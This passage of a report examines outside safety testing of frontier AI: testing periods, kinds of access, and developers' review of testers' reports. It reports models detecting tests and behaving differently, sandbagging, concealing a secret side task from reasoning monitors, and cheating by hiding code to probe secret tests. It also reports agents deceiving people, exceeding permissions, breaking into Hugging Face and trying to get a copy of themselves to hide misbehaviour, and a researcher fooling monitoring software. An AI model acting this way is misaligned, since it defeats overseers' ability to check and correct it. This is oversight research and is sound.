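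Companies may also object that questions this informative could let an auditor copy the model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proposes a compromise in which each question covers one person from every group, and the auditor never sees the prediction for any individual.

Cryptography offers a more direct check that the audited model is the one in use. The company publishes a digest of its model, which works like a fingerprint, and attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each answer. The proof shows that the fingerprinted model produced the answer, without revealing the model itself. If customers receive these proofs with their own decisions, anyone can check that they and the auditor dealt with the same model, but the company can still use a different model for everyone else if only the auditor receives them. The auditor needs proofs collected from real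 customers and a fingerprint the company can't quietly replace.

Researchers have built cryptographic methods for auditing models. Godinot and colleagues list proofs that a company trained a decision tree fairly, audits that reveal neither the model nor the data, and certificates that cover the data a system receives in use. They note that these methods need the company's active cooperation and can take a lot of computing. Secure hardware is an alternative, but the auditor then has to trust its manufacturer. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the cryptographic methods had yet to be adopted. If the company chose the records, a valid proof would show only that the right model did well on them, even if they don't represent the people the system affects.

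### How often companies do this

None of these fairness papers reports a real case of a company cheating. The researchers built or simulated the unfair systems themselves, mostly using public data, so their results show that cheating is possible but not how common it is, and no estimate seems to exist. The lack of known cases is weak reassurance, because several of the methods are designed to escape detection.

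The closest documented case involves advertising. In 2025 Reuters reported that Meta had tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used when they searched its Ad Library for scams. Godinot and colleagues recount that Meta repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found, which made the problem look smaller than it was. Meta cleaned up the part of its service that it knew the regulators would inspect, without falsifying an answer.

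Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention two other cases involving Meta. Researchers found inconsistencies in data the company had shared through the Social Science One program. Critics of a study on political polarization found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently during the research than before it. Neither discovery proves that Meta meant to mislead anyone. The clearest proof of intent comes from the car industry, where Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

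Private testing on Chatbot Arena is better documented than any of the tricks for making an unfair system pass a fairness test, and the leaderboard's rules allowed it. Employers in New York also have simpler options than forging an explanation. An employer with little data of its own can lawfully post an audit based on random scores.

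## How much time and model access do outside testers of frontier models get?

Outside testers of frontier models usually get between a few days and four weeks with a model before its release, judging by the cases that companies and testers have disclosed. They normally have black-box access and seldom get to examine the model's internal workings. Limits on either time or access can make them miss a dangerous ability.

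### Disclosed testing periods

A few organizations appear repeatedly in these disclosures. METR, a nonprofit, measures how well models carry out long tasks without human help. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. SecureBio tests what models can do in biology and biosecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, also take part.

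*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the testing periods disclosed up to April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so there may be errors, but most entries quote a system card or the tester's own report. Anthropic gives the same details for UK AISI and Apollo in its system card for Opus 4.6.

| Model and release | Tester | When the tester had the model | Work reported |
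|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Unnamed outside groups | "A number of weeks" | Not stated |
| o1-mini, September 12, 2024 | METR | August 28 to September 9 | Not stated separately |
| o1-preview, September 12, 2024 | METR | September 3 to 9 | Not stated separately |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Not stated | Mostly within one week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Not stated |
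| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Not stated | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | METR | From July 10 | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 29, 2025 | UK AISI | From September 22 | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | From November 4 | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 24, 2025 | UK AISI | From November 13 | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week | At least 2–3 days |
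| Claude Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | UK AISI | Not stated | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo | From January 24 | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Not stated | April 2 to 9 |

Outside testers can have access to a model for much longer than they spend testing it. CAISI had Claude Opus 4.5 for a week, but the disclosure mentions only "at least 2–3 days" of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior). METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release, worked on it for three weeks, and shared preliminary results six days before the launch. The two figures for o3 and o4-mini may describe the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days.

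METR first got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its launch. That is 20 working days, the minimum described as appropriate for most tests in the European Union's code of practice. Every other access period in the table with a stated length is shorter. About ten weeks before GPT-4o launched in May 2024, OpenAI gave some red-teamers versions of the model, but it did not say how long any one of them had access.

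The table shows no clear trend. METR's longest periods were with OpenAI in 2025, and several of the shortest involved Anthropic. But the testers were doing different jobs, and a government team checking one kind of misbehavior may need less time than a nonprofit measuring a model's general abilities.

Cases where the testing period is undisclosed may also differ from the disclosed ones. The compilation has no Google model after Gemini 1.5 Pro, and none from Meta or xAI. For GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June 2026, METR (2026) listed the access that OpenAI provided but not how long METR had it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, among the models METR has evaluated with a developer's cooperation, but it doesn't give a testing period either. A developer that had given outsiders two months would have some reason to advertise it,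 so the lack of disclosure is weak evidence that such long periods are rare.

Testers may not be free to disclose what access they lacked. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) warns staff that even confirming that METR lacks access to something can reveal a secret. This precaution is sensible, but it means outsiders can't infer anything from METR's silence about a model.

### What a short period prevents

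A tester with three working days can do little except run tests it already has. Designing a new test means inventing a scenario, building the software around it, trying it on the model and fixing what goes wrong. Charnock and colleagues think testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt existing ones or repeat those that failed. They expect short tests to reveal mainly obvious vulnerabilities.

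Testers also need time to get the best performance out of a model. A model's score can depend heavily on its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools, keep notes and try again after a mistake, so a capable model with a poor scaffold looks weak. Even developers sometimes fail to get a model's best performance. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could plan rare, well-timed acts of sabotage, and concluded that the model was "clearly under-elicited", meaning that the test had failed to draw out its real ability. It had no replacement test ready. An outside tester with only a week might not have noticed the problem.

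Reading the transcripts, the full records of what a model did, can take longer than running the tests. Suppose a tester gives a model 100 tasks and runs each ten times. At ten minutes per transcript, one person would need about four working weeks to read all 1,000. Testers therefore use other AI models to pick out suspicious transcripts, but people still have to check those. If the transcripts aren't reviewed, a score can be meaningless. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of the model cheating on its tasks.

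Rare behavior is harder still to rule out. If a tester runs 1,000 trials and sees no sabotage, the true rate could be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. A model that faced a million similar situations a day could then commit sabotage 3,000 times a day. UK AISI acknowledged this problem with its tests of Opus 4.6, noting that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely or wait until it was confident of escaping detection. More days of testing would allow more trials but would not help detect a model that waits.

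A tester who starts a month early may examine a checkpoint quite unlike the released model, which Charnock and colleagues count as a drawback of longer tests. Even in its seven days with GPT-4.5, METR tested an earlier checkpoint. A developer could give testers an early version to build their tests on, then a few days with the final model to repeat the important ones. UK AISI worked mainly on an early snapshot of Opus 4.6, then confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model.

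### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday, January 24, 2026, and another the following Monday. Anthropic released the model on Thursday, February 5, so Apollo had at most eight working days with the second checkpoint before release. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time than the dates suggest.

In preliminary tests Apollo found no "egregious misalignment", meaning no flagrant pursuit of goals its developer would reject. But the model often remarked that it was probably being tested. A model may behave better when it suspects a test, so Apollo could learn little from its good behavior about how it would act in real use. Apollo believed that learning much more would require substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, so it declined to give a formal assessment.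 In a summary that Apollo co-wrote and endorsed, Anthropic told readers not to treat the testing as evidence "for or against the alignment" of the model.

UK AISI did reach conclusions about the same model, after three working days. It gave Opus 4.6 tasks inside a simulated AI company and found no attempt to sabotage safety research. The model refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Opus 4.5. It mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for the two older models.

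The low figure offers limited reassurance, because Opus 4.6 was apparently better than older models at spotting tests while mentioning them less. When UK AISI showed it one test and one real conversation, it identified the test 80% of the time, more often than Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5. When shown a single conversation, it recognised it as a test 45.5% of the time, compared with 15% for Sonnet 4.5 and 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Apollo's report of frequent remarks about testing doesn't contradict the low figure, because Apollo and UK AISI used different scenarios.

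UK AISI published its findings and listed the model's awareness of tests as a limitation. Apollo judged that the same problem left it with nothing worth publishing. Both choices are defensible. UK AISI asked a narrow question and compared the model's answers with those of two earlier models, which can be informative even if all three suspected a test. Judging whether the model was scheming would have required more confidence that it wasn't changing its behavior because it suspected a test.

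It is unclear how much an extra month would have helped. Apollo might have built scenarios the model took for real, or the model might have recognised those as tests too. In its section on Apollo, Anthropic doesn't say whether Apollo asked for an extension or was offered one. It says only that it remains interested in working with Apollo and others on the problem.

*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic buried Apollo's result as a procedural footnote when it should have caused alarm. It is unfair to say Anthropic buried the result, since it gave the result its own section and printed Apollo's summary there. The essay has a stronger case that the result should have caused alarm, because nothing in that section suggests that the lack of an assessment affected the release.

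Apollo's refusal also avoided misleading readers. A statement that Apollo had found no egregious misalignment would have been true, but many readers would have taken it to mean that Apollo had judged the model safe.

### What each kind of access can reveal

Extra time with a model is of limited use to a tester who can't see the relevant evidence. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that rigorous audits need more than black-box access. According to a 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues, their argument was that black-box testing had proved unreliable for finding backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behavior) and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat its safeguards). Casper also co-wrote the 2026 paper, so the two papers are not independent.

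Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. For the model itself, they place grey-box access between black-box and white-box access. It gives a partial view of the model's internals or lets testers train it further. Each kind of access helps testers avoid a particular mistake:

| What the tester gets | Wrong conclusion it helps to avoid |
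|---|---|
| The model before release | The model is safe to release, because nobody outside has tried it |
| A version without safeguards | The model lacks an ability, when it only refused to use it |
| The raw chain of thought | The model failed honestly, or succeeded honestly |
| Probabilities of each next word | The model never does something, when it does so rarely |
| Fine-tuning (further training on the tester's own data) | Safety training removed an ability, when it only hid it |
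| Internal activity and weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) | The model behaves well, when it has only recognised the test |
| Internal documents | The tested setup matches the one that people will use |

Some outside testers have had access to models without safeguards since at least 2024. That year, Google's outside testers could turn down or turn off the safety filters on Gemini 1.5 Pro, as a comment on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* pointed out. In 2026, OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards. But not all testers get this access. In mid-2026, a commenter on the LessWrong essay *Model access for third-parties* reported that Apollo could use Anthropic's Claude Fable only with strict filters on AI research. A METR employee added that always working under those filters would badly affect METR's ability to measure how well a model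 does AI research. A low score could then mean that the filter had blocked the work.

GPT-5's raw chain of thought helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. But access to this text may become less useful. When Anthropic told its models to secretly complete a harmful side task while doing ordinary work, Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, but Opus 4.6 did so only 26% of the time. A tester who searched the newer model's reasoning for signs of sabotage would find fewer, even though the model was following the same kind of instruction.

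Access to next-word probabilities saves testers time as well as improving accuracy. Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of beginning its answer to a dangerous request with "Sure". A black-box tester who asks 1,000 times has less than a 10% chance of seeing that answer. A tester who can see the probability of each possible first word can measure that chance by asking once.

Fine-tuning access matters most when someone else could retrain the model later. Safety training might teach a model to refuse every question about making a nerve agent without removing the information from the model. A few hours of further training could then make it answer. A tester who can't fine-tune the model would accurately report the refusals but might wrongly conclude that the model lacks the information.

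An Anthropic experiment on Opus 4.6 shows what access to a model's internal activity can add to testing. The researchers recorded this activity while the model read that it was being tested, and again while it read that it was having an ordinary conversation. They used the difference between the two recordings to identify a pattern associated with being tested, then suppressed that pattern during a large set of simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior.

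With the pattern suppressed, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more, mainly by cooperating with people who wanted to misuse it. Suppressing three similar patterns had much smaller effects. In separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misconduct stayed near zero. Anthropic noted that wondering about a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the model would also wonder about tests in real use. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the model was behaving well for show, but it does address the problem that stopped Apollo, and it can't be run with black-box access.

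### What the developer tells the tester

Charnock and colleagues sort the information that testers might receive into four kinds: training data, the setup in which people will use the model, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. For each, they describe minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure. For test results, a minimal disclosure might be a yes-or-no answer to whether the developer's results conflict with the outside tester's. A substantial disclosure would add the test methods and sample sizes, and a comprehensive one would add the full internal reports and transcripts.

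OpenAI gave METR a minimal assurance about GPT-5, confirming that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own results. METR wrote that OpenAI's answers to a checklist of similar questions made it more confident that the measurements were not misleading. Such answers can expose a misunderstanding, but they don't protect against a developer that lies or has made a mistake in its own tests. Full transcripts would let the outside tester check the developer's answers.

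Charnock and colleagues then combine access and information into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Significant jumps in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the results |

The levels would make tests easier to compare, but two testers at AL1 could have very different chances of discovering a dangerous ability, depending on whether they got the raw chain of thought and a version of the model without safeguards. Papers also use the terms differently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) includes training data and development documents in white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues treat them separately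 as information.

Matching the level to the model's risk is also somewhat circular, because someone, usually the developer, has to decide whether a model is a minor update before the outside tests begin. A model that turned out to be unexpectedly dangerous would have received the weakest tests.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR received the widest outside access described so far, for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information, including how their staff used AI agents, how they monitored those agents and what had gone wrong. In February and March, METR assessed the companies' use of AI as a whole, instead of testing one model just before release.

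METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

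A tester who could only query a model would not have had some of this evidence. The companies told METR enough about their models' architecture for it to conclude that none of the most capable ones could reason at length without a visible chain of thought, which the companies' monitors partly relied on reading. The companies also told METR about incidents they had not made public. With this evidence and its own tests, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work, or to appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

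The deepest access was at Anthropic, where a METR researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat the software that watches the company's AI agents. Acting in place of a model, the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. A pre-release test of a model's abilities would not have found this weakness, because it was in the company's systems. But the researcher had planned the attacks in private notes, and METR judged that monitors reading those notes would have caught them almost immediately. Current models have to do much of their planning in text that monitors can read, so METR concluded that the same attacks would be very hard for them.

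The progress report is a short account for METR's supporters and doesn't list what the companies withheld or the terms they set. It does show some limits on the evidence, such as METR's reliance on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look readable. If a company had done so, knowingly or by accident, its model's reasoning could look clear but leave out what mattered.

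Access also differed between the four companies. The researcher at Anthropic tested only some of the company's monitoring and security systems, according to METR's list of publications. One person from METR and one from the AI safety organization Redwood Research ran a similar three-week test at OpenAI, which was published in October 2026 and also found new vulnerabilities. METR's list includes no such test at Google or Meta, so its conclusions about those companies' monitors must therefore rest more on what the companies said.

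METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies have given it free use of their models. A company that dislikes the results can still refuse access next time.

### Developers' reasons for limiting access

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of frontier developers, set out the companies' view in its 2025 report *Third-Party Assessments*. It presents outside tests as a useful addition to internal ones "in appropriate contexts", with developers choosing when to involve outsiders and how deeply. The Forum justifies limits on the grounds that repeating a developer's tests takes substantial time and computing power, and might reveal trade secrets or require infrastructure that the developer can't safely share. It also says that detailed documents about safeguards could help someone defeat them, and that few organizations can do assessments rigorously and securely.

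Hurel and colleagues examined the security reasons in more detail for RUSI, a British defense think tank. They drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including people from frontier developers, and Google supported the project. They list seven risks of giving outsiders access:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- tampering with it
- defeat of its safeguards
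- accidental exposure of information
- stolen login credentials
- access that continues after it should have ended

Hurel and colleagues rate how severe each risk is for six kinds of access, then propose technical, procedural and contractual safeguards. The ratings are useful for planning, but they come from expert discussion rather than a count of incidents, and the researchers call them indicative.

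Secure facilities protect weights from theft fairly well. Testers can work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or they can work at the developer's offices. But someone with enough detailed outputs can still work out parts of a model. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used next-word probabilities to recover details of a model's size and architecture. This is a reason to monitor and limit such queries, but a much weaker reason to refuse testers a version without safeguards, since removing refusals doesn't expose the weights.

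Trade secrets are harder to protect, because testers can't forget what they have learned. METR works with several rival companies, and its staff could accidentally carry know-how from one to another. METR tries to prevent this by giving each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and letting only the researchers on a project see that model's answers. It also trains new staff with mock questioning and keeps a log of slips. A reading room at the developer's offices prevents copying, but the developer still has to trust readers not to repeat what they read.

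Dangerous information raises a similar problem. A model without safeguards could help a malicious tester plan a cyberattack, and records of biological tests could be hazardous if they leaked. Developers can reduce the risk by screening testers and supervising their sessions, and they already have to manage the same risk with their own employees. One commenter on *Model access for third-parties* expects companies to build systems that stay secure even if an employee turns against the company, which would make it easier to admit outsiders. The commenter suggested that companies could probably give access to a fifth as many outsiders as employees without much additional risk.

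Outside testers are still attractive targets for attackers. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and had later systematically probed its systems. It believes they obtained no sensitive information. The incidents support developers' concern about small organizations, but they don't show that METR's protections for unreleased models failed.

Security concerns explain the limits on the depth of access better than they explain the short testing periods. Once a developer has trusted an outsider with an unreleased model, ten days of supervised testing are only slightly riskier than three. Anthropic trusted UK AISI, a government body, with an early snapshot of Opus 4.6, but the testing lasted only three working days. Anthropic doesn't say who set that length, and the institute may have been short of staff, but a secure facility wouldn't have made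 the testing longer in either case.

Nor does working at the developer's offices guarantee access to the right model, as the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in found.

Release schedules are the more likely reason for short testing periods. A longer test can delay a launch, and a developer may lose sales and attention from a delay of two weeks. Reading rooms and encrypted connections can't prevent that loss. Anthropic itself said the testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was done at "fairly short notice", according to miclchen.

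METR assesses companies periodically, whether or not they are about to release a model, and carried out a second round between August and October 2026. It considers this much more promising for judging the risk of misaligned AI than testing a single model at its release. Testers have no launch date to meet, and they can examine models that a company uses internally but may never sell. But a company can release a new model between rounds after only a few days of outside testing.

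## Who approves what outside testers publish?

METR opened its June 2026 evaluation report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a note on its own independence. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. In the approved version, METR said it could not reliably measure the model's abilities because the model cheated so often.

METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. OpenAI had provided the final model, a version without safeguards, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up its coding software, and updated answers to an earlier questionnaire. With METR's standard test software, GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any public model METR had evaluated. On one task it hid code in its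 trial submissions to learn about the secret tests, and on another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted these attempts:

| Cheating counted as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Neither (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | More than 270 hours | Not given; too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

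METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still doubted that the model could fully automate AI research, partly because of the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly because of benchmark scores OpenAI had shared.

### What OpenAI could block

In a footnote to the note on independence, METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company's reviewers would check for confidential information and intellectual property, not judge conclusions about safety or risk. METR says it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. It could freely publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

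The informal understanding was therefore much narrower than the legal right. If a future finding threatened a launch, OpenAI's lawyers could rely on the contract, while METR could cite only the understanding.

The cheating result is weak evidence of how OpenAI would behave in that situation. METR could probably have repeated much of the test on the public version of the model, so blocking the result would have achieved little. The post also describes internal incidents that OpenAI had told METR about, in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. OpenAI could have kept these incidents out of the post, so the fact that it let METR publish them is better evidence of restraint.

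METR's reassuring conclusion is harder for readers to check than its critical one. Anyone with access to the public model can look for cheating, but they can't examine the private benchmark scores that METR partly relied on to conclude that the model's abilities were unexceptional.

### How METR's terms differ

OpenAI's right of approval seems to date from the GPT-5 evaluation in August 2025, when METR wrote that no other report on its website had needed such approval. Lucas Sato of METR later listed some of what the review had removed: details of OpenAI's answers to a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

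The same terms applied to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14 and published the final one on November 19, so the review can't have delayed publication by more than five days. METR's forecast of what OpenAI's models would be able to do six months later relied partly on confidential information from the company that readers could not check.

Anthropic's arrangement is different because it allows editing, which is broader than a check for secrets. For Claude Opus 5.5, in September 2026, METR (2026) had ten business days of access under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. The sign-off meant that Anthropic could not attribute claims to METR in the summary without its approval, but readers can't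 see METR's original draft. METR's note mentions sign-off only for the summary, and the card's opening pages describe the outside testing in Anthropic's own words.

METR's September summary for Claude Mythos 5.1 carries the same note on independence. For that summary, METR (2026) also received scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff. Its June summary for Claude Mythos 5 opened without such a note (METR, 2026).

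METR has also tested models without their developers' help. *METR's Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports and marks 12 of them "Partnership" and three "No company involvement". The three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models are called Qwen. The main arrangements compare as follows:

| METR's work | Who could review the text | Who could redact it | Who could delay or veto it |
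|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, by withholding approval |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Anthropic, by editing | Anthropic controlled the system card; METR had to sign off on its summary |
| Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, for findings that could not be stated without non-public information |
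| AI research at Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, for findings that could not be stated without non-public information |
| DeepSeek and Qwen models | No company | No company | No company |

METR needs no permission for the last kind of report because it tests those models after their release. But the results come too late to affect the decision to release, and METR doesn't get the developer's private records. A tester might accept a company's terms for both reasons.

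### The Hugging Face investigation

METR publicly proposed independent investigations of AI incidents on July 28, 2026, shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, but thought a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The next day, METR and OpenAI agreed on a narrow investigation. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators thank OpenAI for bringing them in. METR needed OpenAI's consent regardless of who approached whom first.

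OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, June 26 to July 13. Six of the seven questions resembled ones in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the benchmark the agents were working on had contributed to their misconduct. That question was fair, because the benchmark's makers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and METR found that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. But the answer also put part of the blame on the benchmark.

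The agreement excluded how the behavior had arisen in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies worked. OpenAI had said publicly that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May and that they went on compromising its own systems after July 13, but METR could not investigate either.

OpenAI at first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out the limits of this selection, and OpenAI invited the investigators back twice. By the third visit, they had about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought, plus 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

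The investigators then checked the records for gaps by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, though parts of many transcripts were missing. This check is much better than accepting a company's assurance that its records are complete. But the investigators couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure and relied on the company's word that it had not edited the transcripts.

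OpenAI could redact non-public information, but not the broad scope and terms of the investigation. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR paraphrased some of the others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used the main model. At the top of the report, METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

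OpenAI influenced more than the redactions. After receiving its feedback, the investigators also made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had specifically denied changing the tone. Some of the investigators' edits may have made the report more accurate, but without the earlier draft, readers can't tell which ones only made it more favorable to OpenAI.

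In a footnote, the investigators also admit they knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected judgment calls they made while drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions, which were severe. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

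### Apollo Research and the government institutes

Less is public about who approves what Apollo Research, UK AISI and CAISI publish. Apollo endorsed the summary in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which shows that it accepted the wording, but not whether it could have published the same words itself if Anthropic had left them out.

Apollo also tested GPT-5.6 Sol for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. In one assessment, the model tried to work out what the test was for and adapt to it. In about 70% of these samples, it was completely wrong about what Apollo was measuring, according to the trade site Forkast. The publication of this unflattering result reveals little about the contract for the testing, since a company may allow a bad result to be published even if it had the power to stop it.

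Anthropic's card also presented UK AISI's findings on Opus 4.6. As a government body, the institute may be protected from commercial pressure, but it still needs a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. CAISI is in a similar position. The details disclosed about its work on Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 cover how long it had each model, but not who approved the account of its findings.

A developer may also publish only part of a government tester's findings. On August 3, 2026, UK AISI told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the permitted scope of a cybersecurity test. OpenAI reported that two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol and that the other 17 involved models from "another lab". Anyone who relied on OpenAI's account would not know which lab's models were involved in most of the events, though a company can reasonably leave a competitor to disclose its own incidents. UK AISI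 also published its own incident report, which METR's Hugging Face investigators cite.

### Fact-checking, redaction, delay, approval and silence

The word "review" covers arrangements that differ in important ways. In fact-checking, the company points out errors and the tester decides what to change. During METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the model being tested and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR might not have found the bug on its own. A company could invent such a problem to discredit a bad result, but the tester can ask for evidence and repeat the work. The company can't use fact-checking to suppress a finding as long as the tester makes the final decision about what to publish.

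Redacting secrets lets the company remove specific information. Security can justify a redaction when the information would help someone steal a model or defeat its safeguards. It is a weaker reason to redact trade secrets, which companies usually protect from competitors rather than attackers. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic cited both security and trade secrets as reasons for withholding information from the public. It said it would instead give outside evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. It had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR would publish the results.

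Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared without most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. The report included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

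Those rights prevent a company from quietly removing the basis for a conclusion, but they don't let anyone else check the conclusion. Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that this matters because researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. An accountant can vouch for hidden records by applying rules that other accountants know. AI risk has no such rules, so a reader has to trust the evaluator's judgment as well as its honesty. METR supports this argument in its own report by acknowledging that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

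An outsider who sees the full text can at least judge the redactions. Anthropic gave METR its unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) assessed the redactions against four criteria and tried to indicate where its own conclusions relied on non-public evidence.

Delaying publication gives a company time to fix the problem a tester has found. If a tester finds a way past the software that monitors a company's AI agents, publishing the method at once could help others use it. The delay needs a fixed end date, because otherwise a company can suppress a result by never finishing the repair. The pymetrics contract gave the company 30 days.

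Testers may also have to wait for a product launch before they can publish. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23, but the summary came out almost seven weeks later, with the model's system card on November 9. Four days before the summary appeared, METR had published a much better-informed assessment of Anthropic, so it had to refer readers of the summary to that earlier publication for its latest views. Keeping an unreleased model secret is a reasonable commercial aim, but nobody was using the delay to fix anything.

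Approval is the most dangerous of these terms, because it can let a company block a conclusion that reveals no secrets. Security doesn't justify that, since the company can redact a sentence that explains how to defeat a safeguard and leave the finding that the safeguard failed. OpenAI's legal right was narrower than a general veto, but the most important evidence about risk increasingly comes from inside the companies, and a company can block more of a report when the tester has learned more there.

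Keeping a test's existence secret can be justified before a model's release. Under METR's confidentiality policy, only the researchers directly involved may know which developer it is working with on an unreleased model, and when. This protects launch plans and makes it harder for an attacker to learn who holds a valuable model. Both reasons largely disappear once the model is public. If the test is still kept secret then, and the company has also refused to approve the report, outsiders won't know to ask about it.

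### Why readers can't count the missing reports

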